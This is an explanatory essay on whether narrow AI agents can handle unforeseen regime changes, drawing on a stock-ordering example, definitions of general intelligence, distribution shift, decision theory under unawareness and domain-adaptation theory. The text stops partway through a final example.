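# Can narrow AI agents cope with unforeseen regime changes, and is general intelligence the remedy?

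## The argument and its terms

An AI agent is a program that observes part of the world and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers usually train it before deploying it, on past records or in a simulator, for the conditions they expect it to meet. Those conditions can later change in ways nobody expected. A war, a pandemic or a new law can alter how long deliveries take, what people buy or what a firm may sell. A regime change is a lasting shift of this kind, after which earlier relationships no longer hold. Some people conclude that no amount of preparation for a single job can equip an agent to cope with such shifts. They think only a system with general intelligence can independently run open-ended work, meaning work whose future situations nobody can list in advance.

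### A stock-ordering agent

In this hypothetical example, an agent orders stock for a shop that sells exactly 100 units every day. Delivery times are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 days and a standard deviation of 2 days. The agent decides only how low the stock may fall before it reorders.

Suppose the owner wants to get through 95% of deliveries without running out. In a normal distribution, 95% of cases lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the stock has to last 20 + 1.645 × 2 = 23.29 days. At 100 units a day, that is about 2,330 units.

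Then a war closes the sea route. Ships take a longer route, and deliveries now take 35 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days. The agent still reorders when stock falls to 2,330 units, which last 23.3 days. To arrive before stock runs out, a ship must be at least (35 − 23.3) / 5 = 2.34 standard deviations faster than the new average, which has about a 1% chance of happening. The shelves are empty for an average of nearly 12 days per delivery.

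Only the stock level needs to change. With the new delivery times, the old formula gives 35 + 1.645 × 5 = 43.2 days of stock, or about 4,320 units. Learning the new delivery times soon enough is harder. If the agent has only its own delivery records, it has little evidence of a change on day 23, when the shelves are almost bare. The missing ship is then 1.5 standard deviations late, and under the old conditions one delivery in fifteen was at least that late. By day 27 the delay would have been a one-in-4,000 event under the old conditions, which is strong evidence of a change, but the shop has had nothing to sell for almost four days. A manager who read about the closure on the day of the order would have had three weeks to look for another supplier.

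### Policies, fixed and learning

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The stock agent's policy is "order when the stock falls to 2,330". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines machine intelligence, gives the general form, in which an agent is a function, π, that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and past actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.

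The training distribution is the range of situations an agent met in training and how often it met each. For the shop, it consists of delivery times scattered around 20 days, with almost none beyond 27. A narrow agent is one built and trained for one kind of task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, places the narrowest agents at the bottom of its scale of generality. These agents master one specific task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that ability even to closely related domains.

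Narrow agents differ in whether they keep learning after training, as a game described by Legg and Hutter illustrates. In each round, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether no heads, one head or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess one head in every round. An agent that does so regardless of the results has a fixed policy, meaning one that no longer changes after training. An agent that keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins seem biased is a narrow learner, meaning an agent for one kind of task that keeps adjusting its policy while it works.

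If the coins are then replaced with ones that land heads nine times out of ten, two heads comes up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so the fixed policy's win rate falls from 50% to 18%. The learner will recover, though perhaps slowly. If it guesses whichever result has come up most often so far, and has already played 1,000 rounds with fair coins, it needs roughly 400 more before its count of two heads overtakes its count of one head.

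The boundary between the two is less sharp than the names suggest. The counting agent also follows one unchanging function, π, because π takes the whole history as input. Only the agent's guess changes as the record grows. In practice, the stock agent is a learner if its reorder point moves when deliveries slow down, whether the change is in its trained parameters or in its memory.

Ordinary neural networks are the standard example of a fixed policy. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet describes how training sets a network's parameters, which then stay frozen while the network handles all later inputs. He gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard because its training data included no sofas. Some recent systems don't fit this description. Chollet reports that all the top entries in a 2024 competition on his puzzle benchmark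 adapted during the test, either by searching through candidate solutions or by training further on the puzzle they were given.

### General intelligence as breadth and as adaptation

People who call for general intelligence may mean breadth, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and environments, or adaptation, the ability to learn new skills quickly from little experience. How strong their argument seems depends largely on which meaning the reader has in mind.

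The best-known definition of breadth is Legg and Hutter's, a distillation of some 70 earlier ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the definitions it reviews. Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. Computers can only approximate K, so the formula is easier to reason with than to apply.

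Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It would earn a high reward in chess but little anywhere else, and chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below an elementary program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. If the rules of chess changed, they write, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done substantial work on it. The stock agent faces the same problem when its market changes.

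A high score on this measure does not guarantee that an agent will cope with any particular change. The table-keeping program outranks Deep Blue, but nobody would trust it to run a shop in wartime. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. An intelligent player will have worked this out well before the thirteenth note and will say yes to it, but this time the questioner responds by shooting him. A player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in choosing the actions one would expect to succeed, given what one has seen. An unforeseen change can defeat such choices, so general intelligence can at most improve an agent's chances of coping with one.

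Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge or adding training data, and the result may be helpless at anything else. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, how much experience it received and how much the new situations differ from the old. By this measure, if two systems with similar built-in knowledge get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this, but accepts that acquiring skills quickly is one manifestation of intelligence.

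Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how far a system can go beyond its experience. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known distribution, such as a delivery that takes 22 days when the average is 20. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's developers could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in other domains, and in 2019 he attributed it only to humans and possibly some other animals. The closed sea route calls for broad generalisation. It also meets the stricter condition for what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, because neither the system nor its developers had encountered the situation before. This condition excludes cases where the agent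 succeeds partly because its developers anticipated the situation.

Breadth and adaptation often go together in people, but Legg and Hutter use children to show that one can exist without the other. A young child adapts quickly to new situations yet fails at many things that any adult can do. Conversely, a machine can be competent at a thousand tasks because its developers trained it on them, without being especially quick to learn the next one. Chollet objects on these grounds to benchmarks that simply add more tasks, because a longer list still measures skill if developers know the tasks beforehand. Legg and Hutter separate the two ideas less sharply. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they state that learning and adapting are implicit in their definition, since an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they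 describe these environments as possibilities "which cannot be wholly anticipated".

### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's conditions will at some time change in a way nobody foresaw.
2. A fixed policy fails after such a change.
3. Wider training does not remove the problem.
4. Retraining and human backup come too late or cost too much.
5. Only a general intelligence can work out a new policy itself.

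Therefore an agent that people leave in charge of open-ended work must be generally intelligent.

Together, premises 1 and 2 imply that the agent will fail, and the other three rule out ways to prevent or correct the failure. Premise 3 rules out developers preparing the agent for more situations in advance, premise 4 rules out people stepping in after the change, and premise 5 rules out a narrow learner repairing its own policy. The conclusion follows only if all three options are ruled out. For example, a shop whose owner can phone a second supplier within a week doesn't need a generally intelligent stock system, however badly the old rule performs.

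Chollet's 2019 paper comes close to parts of this argument. He writes that task-specific performance is the right goal if the system only needs to handle the task as first specified, but that it falls short when the system must cope, without further human help, with situations its creator did not plan for. He also quotes Friedberg's 1958 remark that for machines to practise a profession or "direct an organization", people must either reduce such work to a science so exact that they can tell the machine precisely what to do, or build a machine that can manage without precise instructions.

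As worded, premise 2 is too strong, because an unforeseen change does not necessarily make a fixed policy fail. If the war had added one day to the average delivery time and left the spread unchanged, the old reorder point would still avoid a stockout about 87% of the time, which is a nuisance but hardly a collapse. If the average had dropped to 10 days, the shop would practically never run out, and would merely reorder with some 1,000 more units in stock than it needed. A fixed policy fails after changes that are large enough and in the wrong direction, so premise 1 has to state that such a change will happen within the period for which people mean to rely on the agent.

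The meaning of premise 5 depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means adaptation, the premise is that only an agent able to acquire new skills quickly can work out a new policy in time, which is nearly true by definition. The premise is stronger if general intelligence means breadth, because the agent must then also be good at many unrelated things, and nothing in the shop's troubles obviously requires that. An agent could relearn delivery times quickly and be incapable of anything else. Whether such an agent would be enough is an open question, and proving the premise in the adaptation sense doesn't show that breadth is needed.

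In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet grants that no agent, however intelligent, could react to a future that had nothing in common with anything it had seen. Premise 5 therefore assumes a change that leaves much unchanged. In the example, ships still sail, customers still buy 100 units a day, and the reorder formula still works.

Telling whether an agent has general intelligence is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity, and that a very capable system may fail at tasks that look obvious. If so, neither one failure after a regime change nor excellent results on one type of test is enough to show whether an agent has general intelligence.

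### Ngo's version

The nearest published statement of the argument comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He distinguishes two approaches to building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. The StarCraft, Dota and Go agents of the time are examples of this approach. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and then handles new ones with little or no further training. His example is GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word, which also did well at other language tasks without special preparation. Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, because the boundary between one task and the next is partly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained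 by playing itself and then faced human opponents with other styles of play, which could count as one task or two.

Ngo's test case is the chief executive of a company, who sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches. How to do these things well depends on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its dealings with competitors and governments, and how all of that will change over the coming decades. Ngo argues that developers could hardly train a system for this job directly. They cannot simulate the job, because it involves too much of the world, and they cannot rely on records of it, because there have been too few chief executives. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, often needs billions of steps even for far simpler tasks. He expects developers to train a system on other tasks with plentiful data, after which it would adapt to the job with little extra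 practice. He argues that people become chief executives in a similar way, by drawing on general skills they gained from evolution and childhood, neither of which prepared them for running a company.

In Filan's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo offered three angles on general, as opposed to narrow, intelligence. They were coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thinks they are connected because a system can get by on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, whereas long time spans, varied environments and scarce data all require something that can "get more out of less". He also admitted that nobody yet has a precise account of general intelligence.

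Ngo expects the task-based approach to go a long way where data is abundant, and he was confident that it would deliver superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. With the right data, it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He is sceptical of Eric Drexler's view that task-based systems will scale to superhuman performance across a range of complex work, but he allows that an enormous engineering effort, helped by other task-based systems, might automate even the chief executive's job. He expects generalising systems to get there first, whereas the five premises require the stronger claim that specialised systems cannot do the job at all.

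Ngo distinguishes tasks by how much data there is to learn from, and a regime change can turn a data-rich task into a data-poor one. The stock agent has a long record of peacetime deliveries to learn from, but on the day the sea route closes, it has no data on deliveries by the new route.

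## What makes a regime change unforeseen

According to premise 1, an agent will eventually meet a change that nobody foresaw. Whether this is true depends on which changes count and what it takes to foresee one. Statisticians have names for the ways conditions can change, and economists and decision theorists have tried to define "unforeseen".

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose a system observes X and has to predict Y, and P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

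In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, stays the same. For example, a lender that trained its credit model on salaried workers begins to receive applications from students. The mix of incomes and payment histories changes, but a person with a given income and payment history is as likely to repay as before.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. When one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 8% of the flags are correct. If the proportion rises to one in 100, about 48% are correct, although fraudulent payments look the same as before.

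In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a clothes shop has learned how many coats it sells at each price. Then a discount chain opens next door, and the shop sells half as many at the same price.

An agent acts as well as predicts, so the relation that matters to it is P(s′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ and reward r given the current state s and action a. A regime change is a change in this relation that lasts long enough to make a new policy worthwhile. It is the agent's version of concept shift. For example, when the sea route closes, the same order placed at the same stock level arrives later.

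The classification depends on what the agent can observe. If the stock agent's inputs included whether the sea route was open, "closed" would be a rare input, and the relation between inputs and delivery times might not have changed. The war would then be a covariate shift. The right extra input turns a change in the rules into a rare case under constant rules, but only if someone thought to include it.

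### Noise, rare events and slow drift

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the economists Hendry and Mizon distinguish shifts in a distribution from ordinary noise and from rare events under stable rules. The Oxford Martin School illustrates the difference with dice. Three sixes in a row are ordinary noise. They come up about once in 216 attempts, and nobody can do better than state the odds. Ten sixes in a row are a rare event under the same rules, coming up about once in 60 million attempts. The distribution shifts if a cheat fits a magnet that makes sixes likelier on his own turns. The odds that the other players worked out are then wrong for as long as he uses the magnet.

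One surprising result is rarely enough to tell whether the rules have changed, but a run of them usually is. By Chebyshev's inequality, a result at least 10 standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most one in 100 for any distribution with finite variance. Two such results in a row, if independent, have a probability of at most one in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, however, results that used to be extreme keep occurring because they are now typical.

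Slow drift also changes the rules, but forecasters can extrapolate it. Hendry and Mizon report that the average age at death in OECD countries has risen by about two days a week since around 1860, except during the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. A life table from 1860 would be useless today, but someone who extrapolated the yearly increase would have done well for most of that time. "Lasting" is also relative, since the war and the epidemic only briefly interrupted a long trend but outlasted many business contracts.

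### Why forecasts keep missing in the same direction

Hendry and Michael Clements call a change in the mean of a distribution a location shift. Suppose the mean changes from μ₀ to μ₁. The best forecast from the old distribution is μ₀, so its average error after the shift is μ₁ − μ₀. This error has the same sign in every period, so it doesn't cancel out over time as errors from noise do.

For example, suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units a day for 1,000 days, and then demand falls to 70. A forecast that averages the whole record is 30 units too high on the first day after the fall. After 100 more days, the average has fallen only to 97, so the forecast is still 27 units too high.

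Better information about the old conditions would not have helped. Hendry and Mizon prove that in a stable world, a forecaster who ignores some relevant variables makes larger errors, but these still average zero. After an unanticipated shift, even a forecaster who used every relevant variable is biased, because the expectation comes from a distribution that no longer exists. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, concludes that this makes five standard theorems about expectations lose their relevance to the real world. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises* applies the argument to DSGEs, a widely used family of models of the whole economy, and argues that they fail when they are most needed.

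Some forecasting methods recover from an unforeseen change faster than others. Hendry and Mizon compared two on Japanese exports from July 2008 to June 2011, a period that included a collapse and a recovery. A conventional model, fitted to the years before, forecast too high as exports fell and too low as they rose again. The alternative took the latest month's annual growth rate and added 95% of its most recent change. Neither method predicted the collapse, but the alternative stopped repeating the same mistake sooner. Its typical error over the period was about a fifth smaller (0.098 against 0.124), although it overshot at the turning points. Its residual standard error was nearly double the conventional model's (0.0755 against 0.039) because it reacted so strongly to recent data.

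### The Lucas critique

In 1976, Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, identified a cause of such shifts that has nothing to do with accidents. Economists of the time estimated how households and firms behaved and then used the estimates to work out what a new government policy would do. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour in the light of the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour too. In symbols, next year's economy is

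y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x the government's actions, ε noise, λ the rule the government follows and θ people's behaviour. The usual method treated θ as a constant, when it is a function of λ.

His example of a tax credit for new equipment indicates how large the mistake can be. If firms believe the credit is permanent, each dollar lowers the yearly cost of owning a machine only by the interest and depreciation on that dollar, which Lucas put at 14 and 15 cents. If they expect the credit only every other year, they delay purchases until a year when it is available. In his model, switching the credit on then raises the stock of equipment that firms want about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. For a credit that typically disappears for five years and then returns for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Lucas thought it difficult, perhaps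 impossible, to assess the actual credit of 1962 accurately, because it was so new that economists could not tell what rule firms thought the government was following.

An agent can cause this kind of regime change itself. For example, if a pricing agent learns that an occasional sale doubles the number of coats sold and starts holding one every week, customers will learn to wait for the sale, and the relation the agent relied on will disappear.

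Lucas thought his critique was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting. When forecasters of the day found their equations erring in the same direction for several periods, they shifted the intercept by the average error, and their forecasts improved. They were adapting as a narrow learner would, without any theory of why people's behaviour had changed.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

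In all these cases the rules changed, but somebody might still have expected the change. To make "unforeseen" precise, *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) extends the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, a decision maker can list all the relevant possibilities and assign each a probability. Under uncertainty, which Schipper calls ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to judge. Under unawareness, some possibilities are missing from the list.

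Leonard Savage laid the foundations of modern Bayesian decision theory in 1954. The theory tells people to assign a probability to every possible state of the world and choose the act with the best expected result, and Savage intended it only for cases where the list of states is complete. His son recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if people can always look before they leap, and large if it contains some bridges that they cannot cross in advance. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Designers who train a fixed policy treat the agent's world as small, because they settle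 how the agent will respond before it is deployed.

Evidence can make an unlikely hypothesis probable, but it can't raise the probability of a hypothesis the agent doesn't have. Suppose the stock agent had given a closed sea route one chance in 1,000 and knew how long deliveries would then take. By day 27 without a ship, Bayes' rule would have raised that chance to about 80%. Without that hypothesis, the agent can treat a delivery time of 35 days only as a fluke. Its normal distribution gives every number some probability, but the chance of this one is about three in 100 trillion. The agent could still re-estimate its average from later deliveries, but it would have no reason to discard the old ones.

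Schipper recounts a short proof, by Dekel and colleagues, that the standard mathematics of knowledge has no room for unawareness at all. That mathematics starts from a set of possible states and treats an event as the set of states in which it happens. The proof needs four conditions:

- An agent knows anything that is true in every state.
- An agent that is unaware of an event does not know that it does not know the event.
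- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of a lawsuit. By the fourth condition, it is also unaware of that unawareness. By the second, it therefore does not know that the statement "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the lawsuit" is true. But by the third condition, this statement is true in every state, so by the first, the agent must know it. This is a contradiction, so no such state can exist.

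Economists avoid the problem by giving each decision maker a smaller set of states. In Schipper's example, a firm is worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price, and a buyer knows that an innovation might add $20, but neither has thought of the event the other knows about. A full description has four states, because each event may or may not happen. The owner's description has only two, with or without the lawsuit, so the owner cannot assign any probability to the innovation.

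People can also revise their lists of possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when a new possibility appears, people should lower the probabilities of the old ones but keep their relative odds. If someone had given two outcomes 60% and 40% and now gives a third 20%, the first two fall to 48% and 32%. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested this in an experiment and found no systematic departure from the rule. But their participants did not seem to expect an unknown event before it happened.

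### Novel to which agent, and for which task?

Whether a change is new depends on who meets it and what they are trying to do. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn this into a definition. A state of the world w is novel for an agent if

min D(w, e) > δ, over all states e in the agent's experience

In words, even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from w by more than a threshold δ. The measure of difference, D, depends on the task. Experience here includes everything the agent has encountered, even what it doesn't remember.

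Boult and colleagues distinguish novelty in the world from novelty in the agent's observations and from the agent's own judgment that something is new. A change is imperceptible if the world is new but the observations are not, as in the first days after the sea route closes, when no ship is due anyway. Conversely, a camera glitch can make a familiar scene look new. They measure harm separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available.

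They tested the definitions on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent saw the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. It did not see gravity, the length of the pole or the force of its own push, so it chose each push by simulating the next step with fixed assumptions about them. Reasonable changes to these hidden quantities unexpectedly did no harm, even though they made the agent's simulations wrong. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen the agent's performance, and a stronger force worsened it more. Once that force exceeded the agent's push, the pole fell whatever the agent did, so a more intelligent agent would have fared no better.

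*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to transcription, where letters, writers and paper backgrounds can all be novel and affect performance to different degrees. In the framework's terms, premise 1 requires a change that is new to the particular agent and raises its regret on the particular task. General intelligence can be the remedy only if some better action still exists.

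### War, pandemic, tariff and new tactic

A war that closes a supply route for a year fits the definition. It changes the result of placing an order, it lasts, and it is unforeseen if neither the training data nor the designers' contingency plans included a closure. A two-day closure would count as a rare event, because it would end before a new policy could help.

A pandemic combines several shifts. A grocer may find that more of its customers are elderly people who order online, which is a covariate shift if they buy what such customers always bought. If offices then close and people start cooking lunch at home, the same customer buys different things on the same weekday, which is a concept shift. A designer might have anticipated that many staff would fall ill but not that offices would close, so a single event can be only partly foreseen.

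The tariff is harder to classify. If the agent receives each supplier's price with duty included, a 10% tariff just raises the price, and the agent's purchasing rule may still be right. The government may also announce the tariff weeks ahead, so that every importer knows about it except the agent, which doesn't read news. Importers who know the date may rush to order before it, like the firms in Lucas's example that rushed to use a temporary credit. The agent then faces a regime change in delivery times, even though its cost formula still works.

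When an opponent adopts a new tactic, the rules of the game stay the same, but the opponent's replies to the agent's moves change, and those replies are part of the agent's environment. In a presentation on kinds of uncertainty, Bookstaber lists an enemy's innovative strategy among the possible unknown unknowns, next to an enemy who arrives by time machine with helicopter gunships. In a board game, unlike the gunships, every legal tactic is already in the set of possible games, but the agent may never have met it in training. "Unforeseen" in premise 1 has to cover this case too, which makes it broader than unawareness. An opponent, unlike a storm, may also choose a tactic because the agent is unprepared for it.

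### Foreseen in kind, foreseen in detail

Critics of premise 1 can object that hardly any of this is unforeseeable. Everyone knows that wars, epidemics and new taxes happen, and there are figures for how often. Hendry and Mizon cite the economist Robert Barro, who counted 84 episodes in 21 countries over about 150 years in which consumption per head fell by more than 10%, mostly because of wars. If the data covered every country for the whole period, each country had an episode about every 37 years on average, which implies about a 24% chance in any given decade. The rate has been markedly lower since the Second World War. However, much smaller upheavals could ruin a stock-ordering policy.

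Knowing the general kind of change that might come is seldom enough for an agent to act on. To reroute an order, it has to know which route has closed, which supplier can still deliver and what the new law forbids. Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices. Economists know that oil prices affect inflation and include them in their models, but this does little to improve their inflation forecasts, because changes in the oil price are at least as hard to predict as inflation itself. Hendry and Mizon do not claim that shifts are unforeseeable in principle. They mention surveys, search data and prediction markets as possible sources of warning, though none is sure to help in a given case.

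How much detail an agent needs to foresee depends on what it can do. A firm that holds extra stock or signs up a second supplier is protected against many disruptions without predicting which will occur. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover something they cannot yet imagine and take this into account when they choose, as a shop owner does by keeping cash in reserve for "whatever comes up".

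Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. If "nobody foresaw" means nobody anywhere, many regime changes don't qualify, since somebody usually did warn of the war. The premise is much more plausible if it means that the designers did not prepare the agent for the change in the detail its task requires. Even then, the designers need only foresee a change's effects on the task, and many causes can have the same effect. If they allow for deliveries that take twice as long, the agent can handle that delay whether it comes from a war, a dock strike or a blocked canal. The same precaution doesn't help if a new law bans the product, because then no reorder point is right.

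## Why good results in training guarantee little after a shift

Developers usually decide whether an agent is ready by testing it on cases it did not see in training. Learning theory explains why a good score on such a test usually doesn't guarantee good performance after conditions change. If it did, Premise 2 would matter less.

### What a test score promises

Suppose a spam filter makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 emails it wasn't trained on, an error rate of 2%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the error rate measured in a test of this size has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the filter will misclassify no more than 3.4% of future emails.

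The inequality holds however the filter works, but only if the test emails and the future emails are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Guarantees based on training error usually need the same assumption. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) calls this assumption unrealistic for many applications, such as a filter trained on mail from one address and then used on another mailbox. After a shift, the 10,000 test emails are a sample from the wrong population, and testing on a million more emails from that population would only measure the old error rate more precisely.

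### A ceiling on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what developers can still say when training and use differ. Their result concerns rules that give yes-or-no answers. For every rule h in the class of rules that the developer chooses from,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate in the training conditions (the source), and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new ones (the target). A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

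The divergence term, ½d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules can differ between old and new inputs. It is the largest such difference for any pair of rules in the class. If two spam filters disagree on 3% of the old emails and 33% of the new ones, ½d is at least 30 percentage points. In that case, the old emails gave the developer little evidence about which of the two filters to trust on the new ones.

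The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates in the old and new conditions for any single rule in the class. If λ is large, no rule in the class does well in both conditions, so a developer can't expect to find a good rule for the new conditions by reducing errors in the old ones.

Suppose the filter gets 2% of old emails wrong, ½d is 30%, and the best joint rule gets 1% of old emails and 4% of new ones wrong, so that λ is 5%. The bound is then 2% + 30% + 5% = 37%. Whenever the filter and the joint rule disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of old emails. Their disagreement rate can rise by at most ½d on new emails, to 33%. The joint rule is wrong on 4% of new emails, so the filter is wrong on at most 33% + 4% = 37% of them.

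This figure is an upper bound, so the filter's actual error may be lower. If the filter happens to agree with the joint rule on every new email, its error is only 4%.

Developers can estimate the divergence without correct answers, by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it separates them, the greater the divergence. But this requires a sample of new inputs, and estimating λ also requires the correct answers for them. Developers have neither before an unforeseen change, so they can't use the bound to certify an agent in advance.

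A regime change can also leave the inputs exactly as they were, so someone who monitored only the inputs would not notice it. In the extreme case, every correct answer reverses. The divergence is zero, but a rule that was wrong 2% of the time is now wrong 98% of the time. Every rule's error rates before and after the change add up to 100%, so λ is 100% and the bound allows any error rate.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

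*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can avoid these conditions if it learns from old examples with correct answers and new examples without them. Success requires both that the inputs be similar before and after the change and that some rule work well in both periods. Both are required even when the correct answer for each input stays the same.

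A common remedy for a shift is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones. Ben David and colleagues showed that this reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the learner's data look identical for both.

Even under favourable assumptions, the learner can need an enormous amount of data. Ben-David's overview includes a lower bound he proved with Ruth Urner. Suppose that the correct answer for each input never changes, that no group of inputs is more than twice as common after the shift as before, and that the learner knows a very simple class of rules that includes a perfect one for the new conditions. In the worst case, it still needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N) examples, counting those from both before and after the shift. N is the number of possible inputs, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable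 chance of exceeding it. With ε and δ at 5%, that is about 940,000 examples for inputs made of 40 yes-or-no features, and about 960 million for 60 features. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that most of these examples can come without answers, which makes them easier to collect.

Real tasks usually have more structure than this worst case. If similar inputs mostly have the same answer, Ben-David's overview gives a guarantee even for simply copying the answer of the most similar training example.

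The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, is broader and easier to misread. Suppose an agent has learned the right yes-or-no answer for every situation but two. The two remaining answers can combine in four ways, and any method of guessing gets one of the two right when averaged over all four. The theorem generalizes this result to show that every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all possible relations between situations and answers.

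It follows that no learner can do better than chance on new cases without assumptions about the world. Narrow agents may still do well in the actual world, where some relations are far more common than others. The theorem also doesn't support premise 5, because its average covers general intelligences too. Any limit it placed on a specialised stock agent's ability to cope with a war would also apply to the shop's owner.

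### Shortcuts

These theorems do not establish how often agents fail in practice or how the failures happen. One common cause is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measures the effect on text classifiers. In the training data, a cue involving an actor tended to appear with the correct label. A conventionally trained classifier was right 87.0% of the time when this correlation held, 75.9% on clean text without it, and 57.4% when the cue pointed to the wrong label.

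A second classifier used invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to favour relations that hold across several sets of data. It scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% in the same three conditions. If the conditions count equally, the conventional classifier still has the higher average, at 73.4% against 70.4%. A developer who chose by average score would pick the model that relies more on the shortcut.

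Models can use shortcuts even when a reliable feature is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed this for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of making many small corrections. They trace the behaviour to two imbalances that a shortcut creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. Making the reliable feature easier to learn therefore does not guarantee that a model will avoid the shortcut.

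### Equal on the test, different afterwards

Sometimes the training data do not determine which of several rules is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training process can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently in use.

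Suppose the shop in the earlier example sells exactly 100 units a day. One stock agent learns to reorder when 2,330 units remain, and another when 23.3 days' worth of sales remain. The two agents place identical orders, and no test on past data can tell them apart. Then sales double to 200 units a day. The second agent now reorders at 4,660 units, which still last 23.3 days. The first still reorders at 2,330 units, which now last less than 12 days, while deliveries take 20.

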